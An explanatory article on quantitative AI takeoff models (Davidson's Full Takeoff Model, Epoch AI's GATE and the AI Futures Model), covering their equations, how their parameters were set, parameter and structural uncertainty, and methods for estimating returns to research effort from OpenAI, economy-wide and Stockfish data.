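# Parameter fitting and structural uncertainty in quantitative models of AI takeoff

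## What takeoff models compute and where their uncertainty comes from

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research, or part of cognitive work in general, to far exceeding humans at it. Forecasters disagree about whether it would last months or many years. Since 2023, several groups have tried to estimate its length with takeoff models, which are sets of equations that simulate AI progress step by step.

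The equations in a takeoff model describe relationships such as how research effort improves software or how a shortage of chips slows experiments. The parameters are numbers that set the strength of each effect. Researchers can measure some parameters but have to guess others, and another group might have chosen different equations. A forecast, such as a three-year takeoff, is uncertain for both reasons, and it also depends on what governments and companies decide to do.

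### The research loop

Every takeoff model simulates the same feedback loop. AI systems do some of the work of AI research, and that research raises software efficiency (S), which is how much AI capability a unit of computation yields. Developers can then run better AI, or more copies of it, on the same chips and use it for the next round of research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe this as a research workforce that keeps enlarging itself. They concentrate on software because a developer can redeploy an improved model almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. AI already does part of this work. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showing that its AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from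 a few percent in January 2025.

A loop like this does not necessarily run away. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. He left out the possibility that each improvement takes more work than the last, which Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the papers make AI more efficient, so the same hardware can run more researchers. The first two papers double efficiency. Suppose each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, so the next two need 6 and 18. Two researchers take three months to write 6 papers, and four researchers take four and a half months to write 18. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, so progress fizzles out even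 though the workforce keeps doubling.

If each doubling of efficiency needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Eth and Davidson call this case a software intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that accelerates because AI improves its own software, without more chips. The tipping point is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, so that every doubling takes two months.

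### The standard equation

Most takeoff models express this race with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dS/dt = A · R^λ · S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software efficiency rises. R is research effort, which modellers count in researchers or in money; *GATE* (2025), the technical paper for an economic model described below, has an equation of this form with research spending in dollars a year. A is a constant that sets the overall pace. (Many papers use the letter A for software itself, which can confuse a reader who moves between them.)

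The exponent λ describes crowding. With λ = 1, ten people working for a month achieve as much as one person working for ten months. With λ = 0.5, doubling the staff raises the speed of progress by only 41%, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

The exponent β describes ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by S turns the left side into a growth rate and leaves S^(−β) on the right, so if the research staff stays the same size, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by a factor of 2^β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data.

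Next, hold the stock of chips fixed and let AI do all the research. Doubling S lets the same chips supply twice as much research labour, so R is proportional to S, or R = kS for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of S = A · k^λ · S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate of S rises as S rises, and if λ is smaller, it falls. Modellers usually express this condition through the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1, and S grows exponentially if r equals 1. Because r is also the number of times S doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, it can be estimated from the record of human researchers, before AI has taken over any of their work. Google DeepMind adopted the same equation and threshold in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), and considered the evidence on whether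 r exceeds 1 inconclusive.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference λ − β determines how sharply, so two models with the same r can give different speeds. Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of S then takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. But λ above 1 implies that extra researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way, which Tadepalli's model rules out by assumption. With λ at 1 and r still at 1.39, the same tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

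In that example the equation also sends S to infinity after about 19 months, which no one takes literally. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast, so r must eventually drop below 1. It would be more useful to know how far software could improve before that happens, but the equation doesn't determine that.

The step R = kS is also open to doubt. It is natural if all progress consists of making the same AI cheaper to run, since halving the cost doubles the number of copies a fixed budget can run. If progress consists of making AI smarter, someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth, and Chan and colleagues call their own assumption of a proportional relationship potentially questionable. Tadepalli objects that the standard equation lets numbers replace talent, which implies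 that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead splits research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do at any given moment. Acceleration then requires both that AI become cheaper to run fast enough and that the share of tasks only humans can do shrink fast enough, and rapid progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

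### The loop through the economy

Assuming a fixed number of chips is a simplification for short periods. Over several years, revenue from better AI pays for more chips. Economic models therefore add a loop in which AI raises output, part of that output is invested in computing equipment and data, and these produce better AI.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how the two loops combine. They measure the strength of each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%, and multiply the elasticities along a loop to get its strength. In their model, acceleration sustains itself when the strengths of three loops add up to more than 1: the software loop, whose strength in the simplest case is r; the loop through extra training compute and data; and the loop through extra compute for experiments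 and for running AI researchers. A software loop with r = 0.7 would not sustain acceleration on its own, but it can still be part of one that does if the economic loops together contribute 0.4.

This makes acceleration easier to reach but harder to forecast, because Cunningham and colleagues count five additional elasticities to estimate, including how much economic output responds to AI capability. They also expect the economic loops to run more slowly than the software loop. Output here can mean a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue, and they think the effect is clearly under way at the company scale, since growing firms already buy more chips.

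### Three large models

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (FTM), published in 2023, calculates the output of the general economy, hardware research and software research from capital, labour, the level of automation and effective compute (physical computation multiplied by software efficiency). It estimates the year in which AI could automate all cognitive labour and the length of the takeoff before it. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045 for the year and 3.6 years for the length of the takeoff.

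GATE, which the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, centres on the economic loop. It takes assumptions about investment, computation and the automation of tasks, and computes paths for AI development and economic output. Epoch AI presents these paths as conditional on the assumptions, not as its own forecast.

The AI Futures Model (AIFM), which the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project describes in *AI Futures Model* (2025), computes dates for a series of milestones from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. The Automated Coder is AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's inputs are the leading AI company's expected compute and staff, the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and estimates of how quickly AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing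 and interpreting experiments.

### Takeoff speed and timelines

All three models can produce both a date and a duration, which are easy to confuse. A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach some milestone. A takeoff forecast estimates how long AI then takes to get from that milestone to a much higher one. Someone can consistently expect a late start and a fast takeoff, or an early start and a slow one. Some work deals with only one of the two. For example, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) concentrates on software progress after full automation.

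The evidence for timelines is better, because forecasters can extrapolate visible trends in compute or benchmark scores and correct their forecasts when new data arrive. With Davidson's original settings, the FTM gave 2040 as the date of human-level AI. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than those settings implied, and the AI Futures Project reports that the FTM with newer data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the AIFM, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 within about three months. A later update shortened the group's timelines slightly again. Modelling choices also affect the dates. When the group replaced its earlier timelines model with the AIFM, its median for full coding automation moved three to five years later, a larger shift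 than the new data caused.

Nobody has comparable observations of takeoff speed, since no company has yet run its research entirely with AI. Modellers have to take relationships that held while human research grew by a few percent a year and apply them to a workforce that might double every few months. Kokotajlo trusts the AIFM less on takeoff than on timelines, and thinks that for now disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than evidence about particular parameters. The AIFM's simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to a fizzle in which superintelligence is delayed until more chips are available.

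Durations from different models are also hard to compare because the models measure between different milestones. The FTM's 3.6 years run from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The AIFM measures from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, and with the parameters of Eli Lifland, another of its developers, it gives a 26% chance that this takes less than a year.

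In the AIFM, simulations that reach automated coding early also tend to have fast takeoffs, partly because some parameters strengthen automation both before and after that milestone. Kokotajlo has doubts about this link because if automation comes late, the world will have far more chips by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

### Parameter, structural and scenario uncertainty

**Parameter uncertainty** means not knowing the right values of the numbers in a given set of equations. The obvious example is r. Central estimates of it from AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, with margins of error that reach below 1. Eth and Davidson show how much r matters by starting from AI that has just taken over all AI research and doubles its software capacity in a month. At r = 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so progress slows, but AI software still improves about thirtyfold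 in a little under a year. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so all the remaining doublings together take less than three months. The large models have many more parameters. The evaluation nonprofit METR counts 33 in the AIFM, against 8 in the alternative it presents in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

**Structural uncertainty** means not knowing whether the equations themselves are right. AI research uses both labour and chips for experiments, and a model's results depend heavily on whether one can replace the other. If a very large automated workforce could get by with few experiments, by planning them better and learning more from each, extra labour would keep adding to progress and the condition on r would apply. But if every promising idea needs a large test run, the extra researchers would have to wait for the same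 chips, research effort would stop growing, and even a high r could not start an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe the existing attempt to measure this substitution as inconclusive.

A seemingly harmless change to the equations can alter the outcome. The standard equation lets each improvement strengthen the AI workforce at once, although training runs take months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves that if improvements reach the workforce only after a fixed delay, however short, software efficiency no longer reaches infinity in a finite time, even with r above 1. Growth still becomes enormous, since the exponent of S is multiplied by r once every delay period. The proof requires all of AI's contribution to pass through the delay, so it does not cover a company that improves its models continuously.

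**Scenario uncertainty** concerns what people will choose to do, especially whether governments or firms will slow AI development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has itself proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and requiring AI companies to be more transparent. Cunningham and colleagues note that politics and regulation could hold back deployment even if the technical conditions for acceleration are met. Better data on r would not resolve this uncertainty. Modelers usually fix a scenario and run the model within it. Eth and Davidson, for example, state that unless otherwise noted, their results assume that companies pursue their short-term interests and that nothing in society slows them.

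They also describe how that assumption might fail. During the COVID pandemic, governments tightened restrictions when infections rose and relaxed them when infections fell, so for long periods each case led to about one new case. Public reactions to AI could swing similarly and hold progress near a steady exponential, which would otherwise require r to be exactly 1. Eth and Davidson wrote partly in the hope of prompting people to change course, so a forecast like theirs can help cause a response that makes it wrong.

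## Setting the inputs: measured, borrowed and guessed values

A takeoff model needs a value for each parameter before it can be run. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) explains the values chosen for the FTM, and Epoch AI explained its choices for GATE two years later. These explanations vary a lot in strength, since some values come from price lists and company accounts and others from comparisons of computers with brains.

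*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of competition between AI providers, labels each parameter as observable, inferred from something observable, or based on judgment. The FTM and GATE don't label their inputs this way, but a reader can sort them similarly. Modellers *measure* some inputs from AI data, such as the price of chips. They *borrow* others from economics, such as capital's share of income. They *anchor* some on an analogy, usually with the human brain, and rely on *judgment* for the rest.

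A few constants fit none of these groups because the modeller solves for them. GATE's research equations, for example, contain multipliers that Epoch AI set so that the simulation starts with software efficiency growing at 70% a year and hardware efficiency at 27.5%. The measured trends therefore fix only the starting growth rates, while exponents with much weaker support determine how those rates change afterwards.

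### Biological anchors

One input to the FTM is an estimate of the computation needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs). Davidson could not observe this quantity in 2023, so he started from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. She had estimated it by analogy with biology, using reference points that forecasters call biological anchors.

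One anchor is the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. A common estimate is 10^15 FLOP per second, which comes to roughly 10^24 FLOP over the first 30 years (about a billion seconds). A much higher anchor is the computation evolution performed in producing the brain. Davidson took Cotra's probability distribution over the computation needed for "transformative AI", assumed that full automation needs ten times as much, and cut the probability that it needs more than evolution used from 10% to 4%. His median was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

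Davidson's median requirement is 12 orders of magnitude above the lifetime anchor, which implies that the training methods of 2020 were about a trillion times less efficient than human learning. Biology gives little guidance on how large this factor should be, and the results depend on it. When Davidson lowered the median requirement to about 10^31 FLOP, the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to late 2033, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

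The brain analogy is also used to estimate the cost of running AI. According to Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, a chip that rented for a dollar an hour performed about 10^14 FLOP per second, so matching a brain's computation would cost about $10 an hour. Davidson expected this price to keep falling, and concluded that once AI can do a task, it will usually do it more cheaply than a person.

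### The effective compute gap

The length of a takeoff depends on how much harder full automation is than partial automation. Davidson defined the effective compute gap as the factor by which effective training compute must grow to get from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020, and counted AI as able to perform a task only if using it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. The 20% starting point is somewhat arbitrary. Davidson thought a single success such as self-driving cars might push AI past 5%, and that by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

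His best guess for the gap was 10,000-fold, or four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. He reached it by comparing several rough arguments:

- **Existing AI caps the gap.** Davidson judged that a run of 10^27 effective FLOP, about 300 times the largest at the time, would not be enough to automate 20% of tasks. If full automation takes 10^36, the gap is at most nine orders of magnitude.
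- **Language models suggest about five.** GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. Having compared the two models, Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or a factor of about 90,000.
- **Brain size suggests one or two.** In humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. Extrapolating to a brain ten times larger gives about 120 points, which Davidson thought enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times more training compute.
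- **Partial automation is awkward.** If a company must redesign a job before AI can do part of it, AI that can take over 20% of tasks may already be close to AI that can do everything. This makes the gap smaller.
- **Long tasks may need long training.** If AI can learn 20% of tasks from examples that last seconds, but needs examples that last a month for the others, the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude.

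None of these estimates is a measurement. The brain-size argument relies on 24 successive 10% increases, far beyond the variation among living people, and Davidson called the extrapolation heroic. It also treats intelligence as a single scale, although AI can be far better than humans at some tasks and very bad at others. That unevenness is the main reason to expect a wide gap, since it would let fairly limited AI automate many tasks early. Davidson's figure of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between arguments that disagree by a factor of thousands.

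### From the gap to a three-year takeoff

Davidson then estimated how fast developers would cross the gap. The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates.

Two of the growth rates rest partly on data. Davidson fitted past progress to research spending and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had produced roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software the figure was about 1.25, but with "massive uncertainty" in the historical data. Most measurements in particular fields showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years. Davidson conservatively assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years for training general AI, and noted that a faster rate would bring the date of full automation forward by two to five years.

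The inputs for future spending are mostly judgment. The FTM has a "wake-up" point, when investors grasp what AI could earn, which Davidson placed at the automation of 6% of tasks. He assumed that world spending on AI chips then doubles about every three years, based on recent semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the growth of munitions production in wartime. He also assumed that the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap.

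With these inputs and no help from AI, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years. Further bottlenecks in the FTM lengthen this to 12 years. If AI speeds up research and economic growth as it improves, takeoff shortens to about five years.

Davidson's three-year median comes from running the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. He discarded draws which implied that the AI of the day could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and the median takeoff to about four years. The remaining year came from the possibility that research is easier to automate than other work. The exact median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. (The 3.6 years in *Description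 of the Full Takeoff Model* come from a different version of the model.)

Takeoff time falls more than proportionally as the gap narrows, because developers can cross about one order of magnitude quickly by giving more of the world's existing chips to a single training run. In the calculation without automation, halving the gap from four orders of magnitude to two cuts the time from eight years to two or three. If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap means that useful AI arrives earlier and helps with the research, so takeoff lasts longer but full automation comes sooner.

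### Newer data in the FTM

Users have since changed two groups of settings. The first change was to use Epoch AI's measurements of annual growth in training compute (four- to fivefold) and algorithmic efficiency (about threefold). Together these make effective compute grow about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold under the original settings. This change alone moved the date of full automation from about 2040 to late 2034.

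The second change replaced the biological anchor. If the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and used about 10^27 effective FLOP, then Davidson's assumptions about the gap imply that full automation needs only about 2×10^32. This change alone gave a date of 2032, and the two together gave late 2028. More and less aggressive assumptions about current automation and future growth gave dates from 2026 to 2035.

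The revised forecast rests only partly on new data. The 2.5% was a judgment, which its proponents supported with tests of AI on research tasks and allowed to range from 1% to 10%. This judgment moved the date further than the measured growth rates did. The revised requirement also depends on Davidson's guess about the gap, because the calculation starts from current AI and adds the gap he assumed. The forecast length of takeoff changed much less than the date, falling from about four years to two or three.

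### GATE's defaults

*GATE* gives a default value, a range and a reason for each of the model's inputs. Some inputs are measured. For example, Epoch AI calculated the starting efficiency of hardware by dividing a year of computation on Nvidia's H100 chip by the chip's price of about $40,000, and it estimated how fast chip supply can grow from the construction times of 635 chip factories.

The training requirement comes from Cotra again, this time as 10^36.5 FLOP. Epoch AI seems to have mixed two units. Cotra's estimates assume the algorithms of 2020, while GATE measures effective compute relative to the algorithms of 2025, and Epoch AI mentions no conversion when justifying the default. Elsewhere in the paper, Epoch AI quotes algorithmic progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, five years of progress would lower the requirement by two orders of magnitude.

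Epoch AI set the gap at 0.55 of the distance between the largest existing training run and the full requirement. That comes to about six orders of magnitude, a hundred times wider than Davidson's gap. It chose this value because compute grows by about five orders of magnitude a decade, and several studies expected AI to be able to automate a substantial share of work within a decade. Epoch AI describes this evidence as weak.

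Many of the borrowed values come from economies without advanced AI. The capital share of 0.35 is a typical estimate from historical data. The cost of expanding ordinary capital quickly comes from British data for 1970–2000. Epoch AI based its value for how easily one task can substitute for another on a meta-analysis of a different quantity, the substitution between capital and labour in the United States.

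Values for research can also be applied far from the setting where they were estimated. The crowding exponent λ began as an estimate of about 0.4 for people working on Stockfish, a chess program, which had the best data. Epoch AI multiplied it by 0.35 to convert research labour into research spending, which gave 0.14. It did not convert the other exponent, so the returns to research are about 0.44 when measured in dollars, compared with about 1.25 in the source estimate for software.

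Anyone who wants to reproduce GATE should also check the defaults against the code, because the paper's tables and text disagree in places. Maximum software efficiency is 10^4 in one and 10^5 in the other, and yearly spending on software research is $5 billion in one and $10 billion in the other. For λ in software, the table swaps the default and the lower end of the range. The multiplier that Epoch AI solved for, 0.0307, is consistent only with spending of $5 billion and a λ of 0.14, so it probably used those values.

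The table below lists the main inputs of both models. A dash means Davidson's summary gives no range. The table gives the date of any evidence older than the model.

| Model | Input | Value | Range | Origin | Evidence and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTM | Training requirement for full automation (2020 algorithms) | 10^36 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^39 in comparison runs | Analogy | Biological anchors, 2020 |
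| FTM | Effective compute gap, 20% to 100% of tasks | 10^4 | 10 to 10^8 | Judgment, with analogies | Language models and brain size, 2023 |
| FTM | Doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative research | about 5 | 4.3 to 7.1 | Measured | Graphics chips, 2006–2022 |
| FTM | Doubling time of software efficiency | 2.5 years | 1 to 2 years in most measurements | Measured, then slowed by judgment | 2023 |
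| FTM | Automation level at "wake-up" | 6% of tasks | – | Judgment | 2023 |
| GATE | Training requirement for full automation | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 | Analogy | Biological anchors, 2020 |
| GATE | Gap as a fraction of remaining distance | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Judgment | Automation studies, 2023 |
| GATE | Largest training run | 5×10^25 FLOP | 2×10^25 to 2×10^26 | Measured | Gemini Ultra, 2023 |
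| GATE | Yearly investment in compute | $200 billion | $50 billion to $800 billion | Measured | Company spending, 2024 |
| GATE | Time to expand compute without steep costs | 2 years | 1 to 4 years | Measured | Chip factories, 1990–2020 |
| GATE | Steepness of those costs (exponent) | 4 | 3 to 5 | Judgment | 2025 |
| GATE | Time to expand ordinary capital | 1 year | 0.5 to 2 years | Borrowed | Britain, 1970–2000 |
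| GATE | Capital share | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Borrowed | 2003 |
| GATE | Substitution between tasks (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Borrowed | United States, 2019 |
| GATE | Crowding in software research (λ) | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 | Borrowed from another field | Stockfish, 2024 |
| GATE | Maximum improvement in software efficiency | 10^4 or 10^5 | 50 to 10^8 | Analogy and judgment | 2025 |

Some ranges come from published estimates, and others are a default value multiplied and divided by two or ten. Epoch AI also warns users to keep the substitution parameter, the gap and one other setting inside their ranges because the program that solves the model can become unstable outside them.

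### A default run its developers reject

With these defaults, GATE projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who helped build the model, call this extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). In the same run, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and more than a hundred times the compute spending in the table.

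The investment figure follows from GATE's single planner, who knows the future and invests to maximise consumption over time. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, so automating their work sooner is worth an enormous sum. Potlogea and Ho tested three features that might restrain the planner: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who cannot switch tasks. With all three, growth still reaches 12% once AI can automate 40% of tasks. The first two together reduce AI investment in 2025 only from 24% to 15% of world output.

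They left these features out of the default settings, partly because they worried that adding bottlenecks until the results look sensible would force the model to give the answer they wanted. The worry is fair, but the remaining mismatch means that something in the inputs or equations is wrong. Checking the parameters one by one could not have found the error, since each default looks defensible alone. Potlogea and Ho say they cannot identify the main cause, and they read part of the mismatch as evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

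Epoch AI warns that GATE's quantitative predictions are much less reliable than its qualitative ones, and its 2025 impact report lists calibration to real-world data as remaining work. The 23% figure is therefore not reliable enough to use in a forecast. The qualitative finding that growth accelerates well before full automation has more support because it held under the three restraining features, but it still depends on the planner and the borrowed production function.

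### The outside reviews

Epoch AI published two reviews of GATE with nearly opposite perspectives. In *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the model's assumptions are "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance". He spent about three hours on the paper and could not see how the model handles AI researchers that become better or faster than people, or AI that speeds up the building of chip factories. The scenario labelled as the 95th percentile was much less aggressive than his own median, and he suspected that no parameter setting would reproduce his views.

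Epoch AI also published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who thought the paper's treatment of technological progress would become a benchmark for economists. His main reservation was that the substitution parameter stays constant for the whole simulation. AI that begins by doing routine work for experienced professionals may later supervise or replace them, so the relationship between the two should change. Golub suspected that many of the qualitative predictions would not hold if the parameter could change over time. He also asked how much the conclusions would change if today's exponential trends are the early part of S-shaped curves.

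In the published paper, Epoch AI concedes Golub's point about the fixed parameter and leaves the issue for later versions. Potlogea and Ho partly confirm Greenblatt's point, saying that a software intelligence explosion can occur in GATE only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates, for example over 1,000% a year. They respond to critics in general by noting that some find the model too aggressive and others too conservative, and they take this as a reason for moderate confidence. Moderate confidence is reasonable, but the split among critics does not support the default numbers, because two errors of unknown size in opposite directions need not cancel.

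### Choices for a modeller

A modeller can give each input a single value or a probability distribution. Davidson did both. His single best guesses gave a five-year takeoff, while the median of the random draws was about three years, so combining the best guess for each input need not give the best guess for the output. GATE users can also select presets that set every parameter to its 5th or 95th percentile value. The result of the 95th percentile preset is not the 95th percentile of the forecast, because inputs are unlikely to all be extreme at once. For example, the chance that three independent inputs all exceed their 95th percentiles is 1 in 8,000.

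The probability distribution for each input is also an assumption. Davidson put half the probability between a conservative value and his best guess and half between his best guess and an aggressive value, spreading each half evenly on a logarithmic scale. No draw can fall outside this range, so the results don't account for the chance that an input's true value does.

Davidson also had to decide which inputs move together. Companies that spend heavily on chips will probably spend heavily on software research too, so he gave these inputs a strong correlation. He gave a medium one to the training requirement and the gap. Independent draws would include impossible worlds, such as one in which full automation is close but the gap is enormous. Davidson later thought he had made the correlations too strong, which exaggerates the extremes. GATE contains a similar link. Epoch AI's case for large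 future improvements in software rests partly on the 12 orders of magnitude between the lifetime anchor and Davidson's training requirement, so anyone who lowers the requirement should also lower the room for improvement.

Filters on the draws also go out of date. Davidson's rule that AI could not yet automate 5% of research suited early 2023, but AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, so a modeller repeating the exercise needs a different rule.

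Modelers can reduce the number of guesses by using fewer inputs. METR's eight-parameter model leaves out full coding automation and superhuman research taste, and in its median run AI still does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. But such a model cannot be used to study what would happen if AI did gain the omitted abilities.

Borrowed values need a stated point at which they stop applying, and neither model has one. Economists estimated the capital share and the cost of rapid investment in economies that grew by a few percent a year and in which people did nearly all the cognitive work. A simulation gradually leaves those conditions but keeps the same values. Potlogea and Ho mention a useful marker, growth of 12% a year, which is about the peak that East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century. A modeller could record the year a simulation passes that rate and treat the borrowed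 values as guesses from then on. GATE's default run passes it by 2027, two years after the simulation starts.

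## Estimating the returns to research effort

The returns to research effort, r, are about 1.25 for software in the FTM and about 0.44 in GATE. These values fall on opposite sides of 1, the threshold above which progress accelerates. Modellers calculate r from years in which humans did the research. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on the inputs.

### Dividing two growth rates

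Dividing the standard equation by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

growth rate of S = A · R^λ · S^(−β)

On a steady trend S grows at a constant rate, so the right side must stay constant too. R^λ rises at λ times the growth rate of research effort, and S^(−β) falls at β times the growth rate of software efficiency. These two have to cancel, so λ · g_R = β · g_S, where g stands for a growth rate. Rearranging gives

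r = λ/β = g_S / g_R

The efficiency of computer vision algorithms doubled about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of researchers publishing in the field doubled about every 13 months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.4 times (13/9) for each doubling in the number of researchers.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It needs just two numbers, but it assumes that both series have grown exponentially for long enough to settle into a stable relationship. In a field that has just tripled its staff, the estimated ratio will be too low because most of the benefit has yet to appear. The method also gives only the ratio of λ to β, although their separate values matter for the speed of a takeoff.

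### An example from OpenAI

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI collected growth rates for OpenAI after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. They put annual growth, in natural log units, at 1.1 for the software efficiency of language models, 0.85 for OpenAI's staff and 1.3 for its spending on compute. At these rates, efficiency triples every year, staff grows 2.3-fold and compute spending grows 3.7-fold.

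If staff is the only research input, r = 1.1/0.85 = 1.29, and software progress would accelerate once AI took over the research.

But researchers also need chips for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill assume that a 1% increase in compute raises research effort by 1% times compute's share of research spending, which holds if markets are competitive. They guess that share is between 59% and 75% and use 67%. Research effort then grows at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year, and r falls to 0.96.

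The threshold of 1 applies to a company whose AI workforce grows while its number of chips stays fixed. Only the labour part of research effort then increases, so the number to compare with the threshold is 0.33 × 0.96, or 0.32. This calculation assumes a Cobb–Douglas relationship between labour and compute, in which the elasticity of substitution is 1, and other relationships give other answers.

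The growth rate of software is just as uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written in 2026, Ho gives a best guess of 10-fold growth a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Combining these figures with the same OpenAI inputs gives the following values:

| Yearly growth of software efficiency | Staff only | Staff and compute | Staff and compute, chips then fixed |
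|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3-fold | 1.29 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.71 | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| 50-fold | 4.60 | 3.40 | 1.12 |

Half of the twelve values are above 1. The 10-fold row may match the inputs better than the 3-fold row because the 10-fold figure includes post-training (the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful product), and OpenAI devotes many of its staff and chips to it.

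Even this measure of input leaves out research done elsewhere. OpenAI builds on academic work, and the residual connections inside modern language models came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than the companies' have. If so, counting them would lower the measured growth rate of research input and raise the estimate of r.

### Ideas getting harder to find

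The comparison of research input with output comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) studied how much research it takes to keep productivity growing. For the whole United States economy, they measured research output by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that capital and labour cannot account for. It grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew by 5.15%, which gives a naive ratio of 0.27. They used a slightly different method, assumed λ = 1 and got about 0.32. At that value, productivity doubles only when cumulative research effort rises more than eightfold.

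Bloom and colleagues had to construct the research input by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives a number of researchers adjusted for the price of skilled labour. The adjustment is imperfect, because a graduate in 1949 was not the same kind of worker as a graduate in 2015. When a field expands quickly, the people it adds may also be less productive than those already there. These differences would distort a plain headcount more. Bloom and colleagues dropped cases such as the falling price of light because they could not list all the research (on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs) that had contributed to it.

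Erdil and colleagues refitted the same data with maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, allowing for random variation from year to year. They got an r of about 0.25, close to the original, but could not reject the hypothesis that this research input had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Dividing two growth rates produces a number whether or not one series drives the other. In their view, anyone who believes that more researchers caused the productivity growth must have other reasons.

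### Estimates from software

The data are much better for Stockfish, the chess program used to set GATE's value of λ. Its developers record how much each new version improves its playing strength, and Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into equivalent hardware speedups. They measured research input by the number of tests of proposed changes that the project completes each day. They had 255 observations of efficiency between 2013 and 2024.

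For chess software, maximum likelihood gave r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The naive method divides the annual growth in efficiency, 55%, by the annual growth in testing, 23%, which gives 2.4. That is about three times as high because the naive method works poorly when λ is small, and here λ was about 0.39. A modeller with only the two growth rates would have concluded that chess software was far above the threshold.

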